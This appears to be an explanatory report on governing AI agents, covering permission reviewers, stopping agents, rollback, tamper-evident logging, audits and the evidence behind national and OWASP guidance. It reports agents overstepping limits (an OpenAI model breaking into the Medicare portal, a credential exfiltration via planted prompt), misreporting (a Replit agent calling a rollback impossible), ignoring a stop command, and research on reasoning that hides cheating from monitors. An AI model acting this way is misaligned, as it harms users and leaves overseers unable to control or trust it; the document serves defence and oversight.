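The 52 cases are the most realistic, but there are so few of them that the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous cases, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's, particularly because some file edits never reach the reviewer.

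The experiment with the testers also shows that a tired person may add little. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers blocked 143, only six of which the reviewer had missed. Requiring approval from both would have let through 110 dangerous commands instead of 116. A clerk may do better, because she may know things no model has been told, such as that a supplier closed last month. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

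A reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes is little help if someone has deceived the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt as an internal exercise. The prompt included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. A check against the user's intent would not have flagged the transfer, because the user had entered the instruction, but a network limit would have blocked it.

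A model reviewer may also break the agencies' rule that the AI system must not decide when a person's approval is needed. The company can avoid this question by keeping its approval table, whose fixed rules send every payment to the clerk whatever the reviewer concludes. The reviewer then screens only the actions that would otherwise run without approval. If the invoice agent takes 200 such actions a day, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would block about one harmless action a day.

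### Agreement among several agents

For actions with moderate stakes, the Five Eyes guidance suggests requiring approval from several agents rather than a person. It cites no measurement of how well this works, which depends heavily on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

Suppose three agents each accept 5% of false invoices, and an invoice needs approval from all three. If their errors are independent, one false invoice in 8,000 (0.05³) gets through. If they are copies of one model reading the same white text, the rate could stay close to 5%. The guidance warns that a single compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus among the others.

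Giving the agents different information should help more than adding more copies. Text hidden in the PDF cannot mislead an agent that receives only the order and the draft payment. But ordinary software can compare two account numbers and two amounts with less computation, and it gives the same answer every time. Requiring agents to agree makes more sense for decisions that software cannot make by comparing values, such as whether an unusual invoice matches the work a supplier did.

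### Pulling the plug

The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Typing "stop" into the chat is no substitute, because the model may not obey, as the researcher with the deleted inbox found. Ending the agent's process, the running program, is more reliable but may not be enough either:

- The agent may have started other programs or further agents, which keep running.
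- A scheduler may restart the agent a minute later.
- The bank will still carry out any payment that it has already accepted.

The NCSC therefore suggests controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt the agents' connection to the model. A leftover program cannot reach the bank without a network, and an agent cannot choose its next step without the model, even if it runs on a machine the company has forgotten about.

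For the invoice agent, a complete stop could go like this:

1. The clerk suspends the agent's user at the bank and cancels any payments still waiting there.
2. The IT department blocks the agent's virtual machine at a firewall outside that machine.
3. It disables the key with which the agent calls the model, and revokes the agent's other credentials.
4. It ends the process but keeps a copy of the machine for the investigation.

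A company that rents its agent can suspend the bank user and disconnect the mailbox itself, but needs the vendor to do the rest. Whoever is on duty should be able to take the first step without asking permission, because stopping the agent by mistake only delays some invoices.

The damage an agent does before someone stops it depends on its speed. If the company needs 20 minutes to reach someone with the right access, an agent that sends an email every two seconds will have sent 600. With a limit of ten emails an hour, it will have sent three or four. The six agencies recommend rate limits partly because the limits interrupt malicious activity.

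### Rollback and rehearsal

After a stop, the company has to restore both the agent and the data. The Five Eyes guidance recommends keeping earlier versions so that operators can return an agent to known good behaviour. For the invoice agent, this means keeping its previous model, instructions and tools. Restoring these does not repair a supplier record that the agent has already changed.

To undo the agent's changes, the company needs backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach. Restoring last night's database would also erase today's legitimate changes, so it is more practical to keep a history of each supplier's record, with the old value, new value and time of each change. Staff should also check for themselves what they can recover. In the Replit case, Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback that the agent had reported as impossible. A rollback cannot return a payment the recipient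 has spent or an email a stranger has read, so such actions need approval beforehand.

The agencies also want systems to keep working in part when something fails. For example, the invoice agent could go on sorting emails while the clerk enters payments by hand.

The guidance recommends regularly testing incident response plans and the people who carry them out. The company could plant a wrong bank account in a test copy of the system and ask whoever is on duty to stop the agent and correct the record. It should record how long the agent's last connection took to fail, whether any program kept running, and how long the repair took.

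The company can test its approvals in the same way. It can mix 20 fake payments into a month of drafts, with the software set to block them even if someone approves them, and count how many its clerk catches. The result is more useful to the company than the 13.6% from Anthropic's testers. If the clerk catches few, they probably have too many requests to read or too little information on each.

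## What must be logged, and who should audit it?

The national cyber agencies want a record of what an agent received, what it did, whose authority it used and which systems it contacted. They also want that record stored where the agent cannot change it. For most agents this is only advice, but logging becomes a legal or contractual duty when an agent does work such as ranking job applicants, reading patient records or handling payment cards.

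Someone also needs to review the logs. In 2026, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover from its own records that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal.

### What the agencies want recorded

The Five Eyes guidance recommends that operators keep comprehensive logs and monitor an agent's internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Turner reports that the NCSC's August advice adds records from the systems around the agent. The advice calls for transcripts (the full text of the model's inputs and outputs) and traces (the steps of a run, listed in order).

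| What to record | Five Eyes guidance | NCSC interim advice | What it could reveal about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | User prompts, reasoning and decisions | Transcripts | Hidden text in a PDF reached the model |
| Tool calls | Yes, in a form people can read | Traces | It tried to edit a supplier's record |
| Data retrieved | Which tools it used and what they returned | Access logs | It looked up prices unrelated to the invoice |
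| Identity and privilege changes | Yes, with regular audits | Not in Turner's account | Someone gave it the right to release payments |
| Approvals | Only by implication | Not in Turner's account | Who released a payment, and when |
| Network traffic | Not listed | Yes, with proxy activity | It tried to contact an unknown address |

The six agencies tell operators to prioritise reviewing actions that a person refused, which is possible only if the refusals were recorded. They do not ask for a record of approvals. A company should record both, because after a wrong payment it will want to know who approved it and what was on that person's screen.

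The NCSC wants staff to be able to analyse these records in near real time as well as afterwards. It also recommends treating an agent's activity much like a user's, so that the people who already watch for suspicious logins receive the agent's records too.

### One payment in the log

Suppose the invoice agent, with the minimal permissions described earlier, drafts a payment of 1,840 pounds. A complete entry could look like this:

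| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | 2026-11-0187 |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:14:07 to 10:14:41 |
| Agent | invoice-agent-1, confirmed by its own key |
| Acting for | Finance manager, under her authorisation of 2 November to draft payments |
| Versions | Model version, instructions no. 14, tool list no. 6 |
| Trigger | Email from supplier 311, received at 10:13:52, with one PDF |
| Input | Fingerprint of the PDF, with the original in the invoice archive |
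| Data retrieved | Order 20418 (agreed price 1,840 pounds), supplier record 311 (account ending 4471) |
| Tool calls | Read message, extract text, look up order, look up supplier, draft payment, all successful |
| Permission checks | Four requests to other systems, all allowed |
| Credentials | Reference numbers of three 15-minute tokens, never the tokens themselves |
| Network | Mail provider, supplier database, payment software, model's service, no refused connections |
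| Stated reasoning | "Amount and account match the order and the supplier record" |
| Result | Draft payment 5531, 1,840 pounds to the account ending 4471 |
| Approval | Clerk released draft 5531 at 16:32 with the invoice, order and supplier record open |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint of the entry before this one |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that software calculates from a file. Editing a single character of the file changes the string, so the company can later prove that the PDF in its archive is the one the agent read.

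The clerk released the payment six hours after the agent drafted it. Nobody should be able to edit the record of the morning's draft, so the log stores her approval as a separate record with the same task number. The table shows the two records together.

If white text on the invoice had told the agent to replace the bank details, the list of tool calls would include a refused attempt to edit record 311. An investigator could use the trigger and input fields to find the email and the PDF. Without those two fields, the company would know that its agent had attempted the edit but would have trouble finding out why.

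### Protecting the log

The Five Eyes guidance recommends running agents in isolated areas with no write access to logs. Other software then has to write the logs, so a manipulated agent cannot leave its actions out of them. The proxy can record each request as it passes, and the bank and the supplier database can keep their own records of what the agent did there.

The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against the system logs. For the invoice agent, a simple program could compare the bank's list of drafts with the agent's log entries every night. A draft without an entry would mean that something had bypassed the log or that someone else was using the agent's credentials.

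The NCSC wants logs to be immutable where possible, so that investigators can trust them. One way is write-once storage, which refuses changes and deletions until a date the company has set, even if an administrator asks. Another is to chain the entries together, as in the last row of the table. The fingerprint of entry *i* is

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the function that calculates fingerprints. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A forger who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint as well, so the company should copy the latest one to a separate system, perhaps every hour. The forger can then change only the entries since the last copy without leaving evidence.

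Chaining log entries makes tampering detectable, and write-once storage prevents it. The agencies also want humans to review deletion requests, which would have stopped the software-update agent in their example from deleting the firewall logs unnoticed.

In its February concept paper, NCCoE asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it.

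### Accurate records that mislead

These protections keep an entry as it was first written, so they don't help if the entry was misleading from the start. The bank cannot tell whether the finance manager or an agent using her login released the payment, so an investigator would reasonably start by questioning her. She would have no record to show that she was at lunch and the agent released it.

Agents with their own identities can also leave misleading records, as the procurement agent did in the six agencies' example. The agencies explain that detection tools usually learn what normal behaviour looks like, and an attacker using a trusted agent's credentials may stay within it. The log therefore needs to record who or what prompted each action, as well as which agent carried it out.

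When several agents share a task, each may log only its own part. The agencies describe a payment that passes through separate agents for planning, retrieval and execution, where nobody can tell which agent caused an error. They recommend a single log for everything agents send each other. If each record includes a shared task number, an investigator can find every record of one payment with one search.

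### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had difficulty finding the figures and discovered a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the Medicare health scheme.

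OpenAI told the agency that the model, without an account or password, had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. The model read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in Australian Eastern time:

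| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
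| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports the Australian government's figure of 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, counted from 18 June.

OpenAI had the records during the first 54 days, but it began reviewing them only after the Hugging Face incident in July. That review covered billions of runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review, but no outsider appears to have checked this claim.

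OpenAI then chose to wait 29 days before informing people. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He now thinks it is better to inform people with partial information. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the case in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

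Partial information can be wrong. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. By the end of the month, according to IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An earlier warning might have contained the same mistake, but Services Australia could have closed the portal weeks sooner.

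Services Australia used its own logs to check OpenAI's account. Still, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, which went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes.

The NCSC encourages organisations to label their agents' outgoing requests and to use internet addresses that others can look up. If the requests name the company that runs the agent, a website owner who notices strange activity knows whom to contact.

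No Australian rule obliged OpenAI to report the breach. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, and both would welcome a law. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said reporting would become mandatory. But the government review whose recommendations he accepted recommends only that officials consider reporting deadlines, and it creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

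### Which logging duties are binding?

The Medicare case also shows why it matters how long a company keeps its logs. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have found nothing in August. The Five Eyes guidance gives no retention period, but several binding rules do.

| Rule | Force | When it covers an agent | How long to keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance and NCSC advice | Advice | Any agent | No period in the Five Eyes guidance |
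| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | It serves a purpose the Act classes as high-risk | At least six months |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US law | It works with electronic patient data for a healthcare provider, a health insurer or their contractor | Six years for required documentation, no explicit period for logs |
| PCI DSS | Contract | It stores, processes or transmits payment-card data | 12 months, the latest three immediately available |

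The EU AI Act divides logging duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer. None of these articles requires a record of the model's reasoning.

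These duties were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, including some medical devices.

The invoice agent is not on the list, because matching a company's bills to its orders doesn't determine anyone's job, credit or benefits. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally on it. A company can also come under the stricter rules by accident if it uses a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants, because the Act can then treat the company as the provider, with the provider's full duties.

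HIPAA is the US law on the privacy and security of health information. Its Security Rule requires organisations to record activity in systems that contain electronic patient data and to review those records regularly. It also requires a unique identifier for each user, which is another reason not to give an agent a nurse's login. The rule's six-year retention period applies to policies and to actions that the rule requires an organisation to document, but many organisations also keep their logs for six years to be safe.

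The HIPAA rule applies to an AI company only if it handles the data on behalf of a provider or insurer. If a hospital connects an agent to its patient records, the vendor has to sign a contract accepting the rule's duties. But if a patient downloads her own records and gives them to a consumer assistant, HIPAA generally doesn't apply.

PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's security standard, which card companies and banks impose by contract on businesses that accept cards. It has the most specific logging rules of the three. Each entry must show who acted, the type of event, when and where it happened, whether it succeeded, and what data or system it affected. Businesses must protect the logs from alteration and review the important ones at least daily. The standard covers a hotel's booking agent that reads guests' card numbers, but not an invoice agent that only drafts bank transfers.

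So none of the three covers the invoice agent as described. UK tax rules require the company to keep invoices and payment records for six years, but they don't cover prompts or tool calls, so the company can decide how long to keep those. Six months is a reasonable starting point because it is at least twice as long as the delay in the Medicare case.

### Too much to keep, and too much inside it

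The Five Eyes guidance warns that agents produce very large and repetitive logs, which makes it hard to extract anything meaningful. The repetition comes from how agents work. At each step the model receives the whole text so far, including everything from earlier steps. If each step adds 5 kilobytes and the company stores the full text every time, n steps take up

5 × n(n + 1) / 2 kilobytes

Logging the full context at every step takes only about half a megabyte for an invoice that needs 14 steps, but 2.5 gigabytes for a coding agent that runs for 1,000 steps. Storing only what each step added reduces the coding agent's log to 5 megabytes. The agencies recommend storage-efficient methods of this kind.

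Reviewing logs costs more than storing them. OpenAI's review of possible incidents covers around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and costs more than 500,000 dollars a day, according to Information Age. The company uses its own models to read the data because no team of people could. An ordinary firm has far less to review, but it should still decide in advance which events raise an alert, so that nobody has to read everything.

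Privacy is a harder problem, because a full transcript of the invoice agent's work contains every email it read, with names, prices and bank details. The log becomes a second copy of the data the company was trying to protect, so data minimisation applies to it too. The entry shown earlier includes only the last four digits of an account number and leaves the invoice in its archive, where normal access rules apply. Passwords and tokens should never reach the log. PCI DSS prohibits a business from storing a card's security code after the payment has gone through, so keeping one in a transcript breaches the standard.

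A fingerprint can sometimes reveal the value it was calculated from. A British account number has eight digits, so an ordinary computer can calculate the fingerprints of all 100 million possible numbers in minutes and find the match. Adding a secret random value to the number before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

Immutable storage also conflicts with people's right under EU and UK law to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. A company can encrypt each transcript with a separate key and keep the keys elsewhere. Destroying a key then makes its transcript unreadable, though the log still shows that the transcript existed. The Five Eyes guidance doesn't address whether this legally satisfies an erasure request.

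For most agents, keeping two logs is a sensible compromise. The first holds the short entries and is kept for a year or more. The second holds the full transcripts, which only a few people can read and which are deleted sooner. If a fraud is discovered after the transcripts are deleted, only the short entries will remain as evidence.

### Runs that nobody can repeat

The log has to include the agent's original run, because the company may never be able to reproduce it. An auditor can often reproduce an error in conventional software by entering the same data again, but agents may act differently on identical prompts, as the six agencies point out, because the model's output is partly random and its environment changes.

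Repeating a task is still useful for estimating how often something goes wrong. If the agent accepts a certain false invoice one time in ten, a single repeat would show no error 90% of the time, and five repeats would all show no error 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An auditor therefore learns very little from one repeat without an error. The repeat also has to use the same model, instructions and tools, so the log entry records their versions, although the vendor may have withdrawn the old model by then.

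### Is the model's reasoning evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the Five Eyes guidance lists this reasoning among the things to monitor. It also warns that some AI systems have given false information or concealed their intentions, and it recommends checks that flag any difference between what an agent states it will do and what it does.

A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions what influenced its answer but often omits it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. They then looked at cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, which showed that the hint had influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. These percentages may not apply to current agents, because developers have since replaced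 both models and multiple-choice questions are very different from tasks such as handling invoices.

In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI examined a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers trained the first model not to write down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

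An agent's written reasoning can therefore help auditors decide what to investigate, but it is weak evidence of what the agent did. If the invoice agent writes that it will raise the agreed price to clear a mismatch, someone should investigate immediately. If it writes that the price matched the order, an auditor still needs to check the database's own history, because the agent may have changed the price seconds earlier. An explanation the agent gives later, when asked about an action, is even weaker evidence because the model generates it after the fact, as with the Replit agent's false report.

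Some developers give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. A company that expects to rely on that reasoning should ask the vendor what the log will contain.

### Who checks the logs

Internal review comes first. The six agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis, and regularly auditing changes to identities and privileges. The clerk who releases the payments should not be the reviewer, because she would be checking her own decisions. In a small firm, the finance manager or the outside accountant could do it.

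A random sample is likely to miss rare errors. If three of the month's 300 payments are wrong and the reviewer picks 30 at random, she has about a 27% chance of finding any of them. She will do better by reading every refused action, every first payment after a change of bank details and every unmatched draft, plus a small random sample to catch problems those checks miss.

Penetration testers try to break in with the owner's permission. The Five Eyes guidance recommends regular tests aimed specifically at how agents behave, including whether an agent can get around its safeguards. For the invoice agent, testers would add the planted invoices from its trial to the usual scan of the network. The company should then try to reconstruct the attack from its logs alone and compare the result with the testers' notes. Any step missing from the reconstruction is a gap in the logging. PCI DSS requires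 penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes.

Certification involves an outside auditor whose conclusion customers can ask to see. Two schemes that check different things are particularly relevant to agents.

| Check | What the auditor examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The agent's actual actions, week by week | Problems the reviewer is responsible for or does not recognise |
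| Penetration test | Whether particular attacks work now | Attacks nobody tried, and changes after the test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI: responsibilities, risk assessments, policies, internal audits | Whether a particular agent resists an attack |
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards around an agent, with technical tests of the agent itself | How the customer sets the agent up |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, includes event logs in its list of controls, and an organisation should keep them at least while an AI system is in use. To certify an organisation, an accredited body examines its documents, then checks whether staff follow them. It returns each year of the three-year certificate. A company with a well-run process can pass even if one of its agents has far too much access, provided the company assessed and accepted that risk.

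AIUC-1, a 2025 standard specifically for AI agents, covers security, privacy, reliability and accountability, among other areas, and requires logs of what the agent did. Independent testers attack the agent and repeat the tests at least every three months. The standard's creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents. The company therefore has a reason to want accurate tests, since failures cost its insurers money, but it also has a commercial interest in getting as many companies as possible to adopt the standard.

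Both certificates state a scope, which a buyer should read first because the vendor may have added the invoice agent after certifying its main product.

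## How were the recommendations made, and what research do they cite?

Experts wrote most of the recommendations from experience and then reviewed one another's drafts. The main documents refer readers to other frameworks far more often than to experiments. The Five Eyes guidance ends with a list of 31 further resources, none a research paper. David C's post on prompt injection cites four research papers. In 2026 OWASP checked its experts' votes against thousands of recorded incidents for the first time, and the two sources gave different results for the biggest risk.

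### What the documents cite

The table sorts the outside links in David C's post and the resources listed in the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published with its partners.

| Kind of reference | Five Eyes guidance | David C's post |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' own agencies | 20 | Not counted |
| Other government bodies, including one law | 6 | 0 |
| ETSI, the European standards body | 2 | 1 |
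| Catalogues of risks from OWASP and MITRE, a US non-profit | 3 | 2 |
| Research papers | 0 | 4 |
| Blog, magazine and social media posts | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

The body of the Five Eyes guidance links to one academic paper, *Systems Thinking for Safety and Security*, and to MIT teaching material on the same method. The method traces accidents to interactions between the parts of a system, while older methods look for one broken part. It could help a company investigate an agent's mistake, but the paper dates from 2013, so it provides no evidence on whether any control on today's agents works.

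The chapters on design, development, deployment and operation contain more than 100 recommended practices. The agencies don't rank these practices or give a measured effect for any of them.

They illustrate the risks with five invented scenarios. Four are described above: the procurement agent, the support agent, the software-update agent and the payment that nobody could trace. In the fifth, several agents keep handing one another unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources. Parts of the system fail, agents accept made-up results as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool that spreads false instructions and exposes sensitive data. Each step is plausible, but an invented scenario cannot show how often such failures happen or which control would have stopped them.

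The agencies write that current evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly resemble real use, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Yet they advise operators to use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's access. This advice is consistent with the warning if operators treat a failed test as a good reason to withdraw access but a passed test as only a weak reason to extend it.

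David C relies more on research. Two of the four papers he cites describe ways to limit an agent by design. One presents CaMeL, and the other, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, presents six patterns. The third, a 2024 paper by Microsoft researchers, reported that marking untrusted text cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50% to below 2%. In the fourth, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues later beat the same technique more than 95% of the time by adapting their attacks to it. Together, these results support David C's advice to use such techniques without expecting them to stop an attack.

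Singapore's IMDA illustrates its framework with organisations' accounts of their own controls, including those from Dayos and OCBC. NIST drew its identity principles from opinions collected in a consultation. The NCSC could draw on AISI's tests of agents for its August advice.

### How OWASP makes its lists

OWASP's list for language-model applications began in spring 2023, when Steve Wilson, the project's founder, collected papers and blog posts on language-model security and summarised them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT examples from OWASP's list for websites and asked it to draft a similar one, he recalls in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book. He sent the result to one of OWASP's founders. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security company, that the risks were purely theoretical then. For every edition before 2026, hundreds of practitioners voted on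 which risks mattered most.

OWASP developed its separate list for agents through contributions and review. Its press release (OWASP, 2025) reported over 100 contributors, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work, reported hundreds. Their review board included a NIST researcher and staff of the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and Oracle. National cyber agencies also reviewed the text, and OWASP received thousands of comments. Neither account mentions a vote on the ranking or a count of incidents.

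For six of the ten risks, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give examples such as EchoLeak, the GitHub connector that Willison described, and Replit's deleted database. They give none for abuse of identities and privileges, forged messages between agents, cascading failures, or people trusting an agent's explanation too readily. They call the risks lived experience, not theoretical. That description fits the Replit case, in which a customer's data disappeared, better than EchoLeak, which researchers found and reported.

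Reviewers can notice a missing risk or an unclear instruction, but they can't tell from reading a draft whether a measure reduces losses. Many of those involved sell security products. OWASP (2026) announced F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors, and Wilson is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. Such companies are useful contributors because they see many attacks, but they also earn more when customers take the listed risks seriously. A list they help to write is therefore more likely to include an unnecessary measure than to leave out a necessary one.

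### Votes against incidents

For the 2026 edition, OWASP tested the vote in three steps:

1. The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI.
2. Classifiers read the records and sorted the 6,639 that contained enough detail, or 86%.
3. The project combined the two rankings, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

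Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project's leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The table shows the entries for which accounts of the list compare the votes with the incidents. The ranks come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote and incidents |
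|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency, meaning too much power to act | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Unbounded consumption, meaning runaway use and cost | 10 | 6 | Practitioners' votes drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

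To illustrate the effect of the weights, suppose a risk gets ten points for first place, nine for second and so on, and none outside the top ten. If voters ranked misinformation ninth and it ranked second in the incident data, it would score 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.75 points. That is close to the four points for seventh place, where it ended up.

Prompt injection does not fit this scheme. It would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 points, while a risk that came second on both counts would score nine. Either its lead in the vote was very large or OWASP scored the entries differently. Invicti and ReversingLabs give the weights but not the scores, so their accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

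OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard against these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database. This may be right, but other explanations are possible. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, and a weakness shared by all language models may not count as one. The classifiers may have filed some injections under their results, such as a leak of confidential data. Attackers may also have found easier methods.

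The effect of defences is also hard to test with these data. Many incidents would have confirmed the voters' fear, and OWASP reads few incidents as a sign of good defences, so either result could be taken to support the voters. Counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones would help, as would comparing well-defended companies with others.

The result for excessive agency is more useful to a company using an AI agent, because the votes and the incidents both point to systems with too much power to act. This supports the general concern about broad access, but it doesn't show how much narrower permissions would have helped, because the databases record incidents and have no matching group of companies without them.

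The project's leaders also limit the list to models that work as one component of an application. Help Net Security reports that they refer readers to the agentic list once the model can call tools and keep a memory. The invoice agent therefore belongs mainly under the agentic list, which OWASP published without weighting by incidents.

### How much does agreement between the documents count?

The documents cite one another often, and some have authors or reviewers in common.

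| Document | What it refers to | Overlap with the others |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list, December 2025 | OWASP's list for language-model applications | A NIST researcher and national cyber agencies reviewed it |
| David C's post, December 2025 | OWASP, ETSI, MITRE | His agency co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance |
| Five Eyes guidance, May 2026 | Both OWASP lists, ETSI, NIST, MITRE, the agencies' earlier advice | Includes the NCSC, CISA and the NSA |
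| NCSC post, May 2026 | The Five Eyes guidance, ETSI | Same agency as David C |
| OWASP's list for language-model applications, August 2026 | NIST, MITRE, OWASP's agentic list | Shares a parent project with the agentic list |

The Five Eyes guidance mentions OWASP in five places. David C also cites OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the number one risk, but at the time that ranking was based only on votes. The NCSC helped to develop the UK government's code of practice for AI security, which became the basis of ETSI's standard. The Five Eyes guidance lists the code and the standard separately, and both NCSC posts cite ETSI. If the same advice appears in all these places, it may be one group's opinion counted four times.

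The 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks: three from MITRE, two from NIST, one from the Cloud Security Alliance and three from OWASP itself. A company that already follows NIST can use the map to see which risks it has covered. The map also shows that the frameworks describe similar risks, which their writers could have learned about from one another.

Some arithmetic shows why independence matters. Suppose an expert body recommends 75% of useful measures and 25% of useless ones, and a company thinks a new measure has an even chance of being useful. One recommendation multiplies the odds by three, which raises the chance to 75%. After n independent recommendations, the odds are

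3ⁿ to 1

Three such recommendations raise the odds to 27 to 1, a chance of about 96%. If the second and third bodies just adopt the first body's advice, the chance stays at 75%.

The agencies' agreement with OWASP is some evidence for the advice, but weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Their specialists presumably thought about OWASP's advice before passing it on, and they disagree with it on some points. For example, they warn that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's catalogue focus on language models and may miss attacks that only affect agents.

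David C advises limiting what the system around the model can do because a model does not separate instructions from data. OWASP's leaders reached similar advice in 2026, after comparing their vote with the incident record. They recommend building the system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model. The agreement between the two sources carries more weight because they drew on different information, although the incidents didn't test the remedy.

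### Do organisations that adopt the controls have fewer incidents?

Testing whether a security control reduces harm would require a study that compares the harm at similar organisations with and without it. Neither the Five Eyes guidance nor David C's post cites such a study. Published breach surveys and insurers' data come closer.

The best-known breach survey is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations in 2025. Of these, 13% had a breach involving an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. How strongly the 97% figure supports access controls depends on how many of the other organisations also lacked them. The table shows this for 1,000 organisations with the same percentages, of which 130 had an AI breach.

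| Other organisations that lack the controls | AI breaches among organisations without controls | AI breaches among organisations with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | 13% |
| 50% | 22% | 1% |

In the first case the controls make no difference, and in the second they seem to prevent nearly every breach. Every organisation in the survey had already suffered some kind of data breach. People are also more likely to call a control inadequate after it has failed them. IBM sells security products and paid for the survey, which is another reason to want the missing comparison.

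Insurers have better data because they know what customers said about their security and which of them later made a claim. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared the two. Customers that had hardened their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded functions, were about six times less likely to have an incident than those that had not. Customers that asked for a second proof of identity at login were only 1.4 times less likely. The UK government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. These figures are for conventional security, not for controls on AI agents.

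They probably also overstate how much each control helps. A firm that hardens its servers is likely to train its staff and install updates promptly too, so those habits explain part of the difference. Marsh McLennan earns money from cyber insurance, and the government promotes Cyber Essentials, so both gain if the measures look effective. Still, an insurer that misjudged which controls matter would lose money on claims, so the industry has a reason to get this right.

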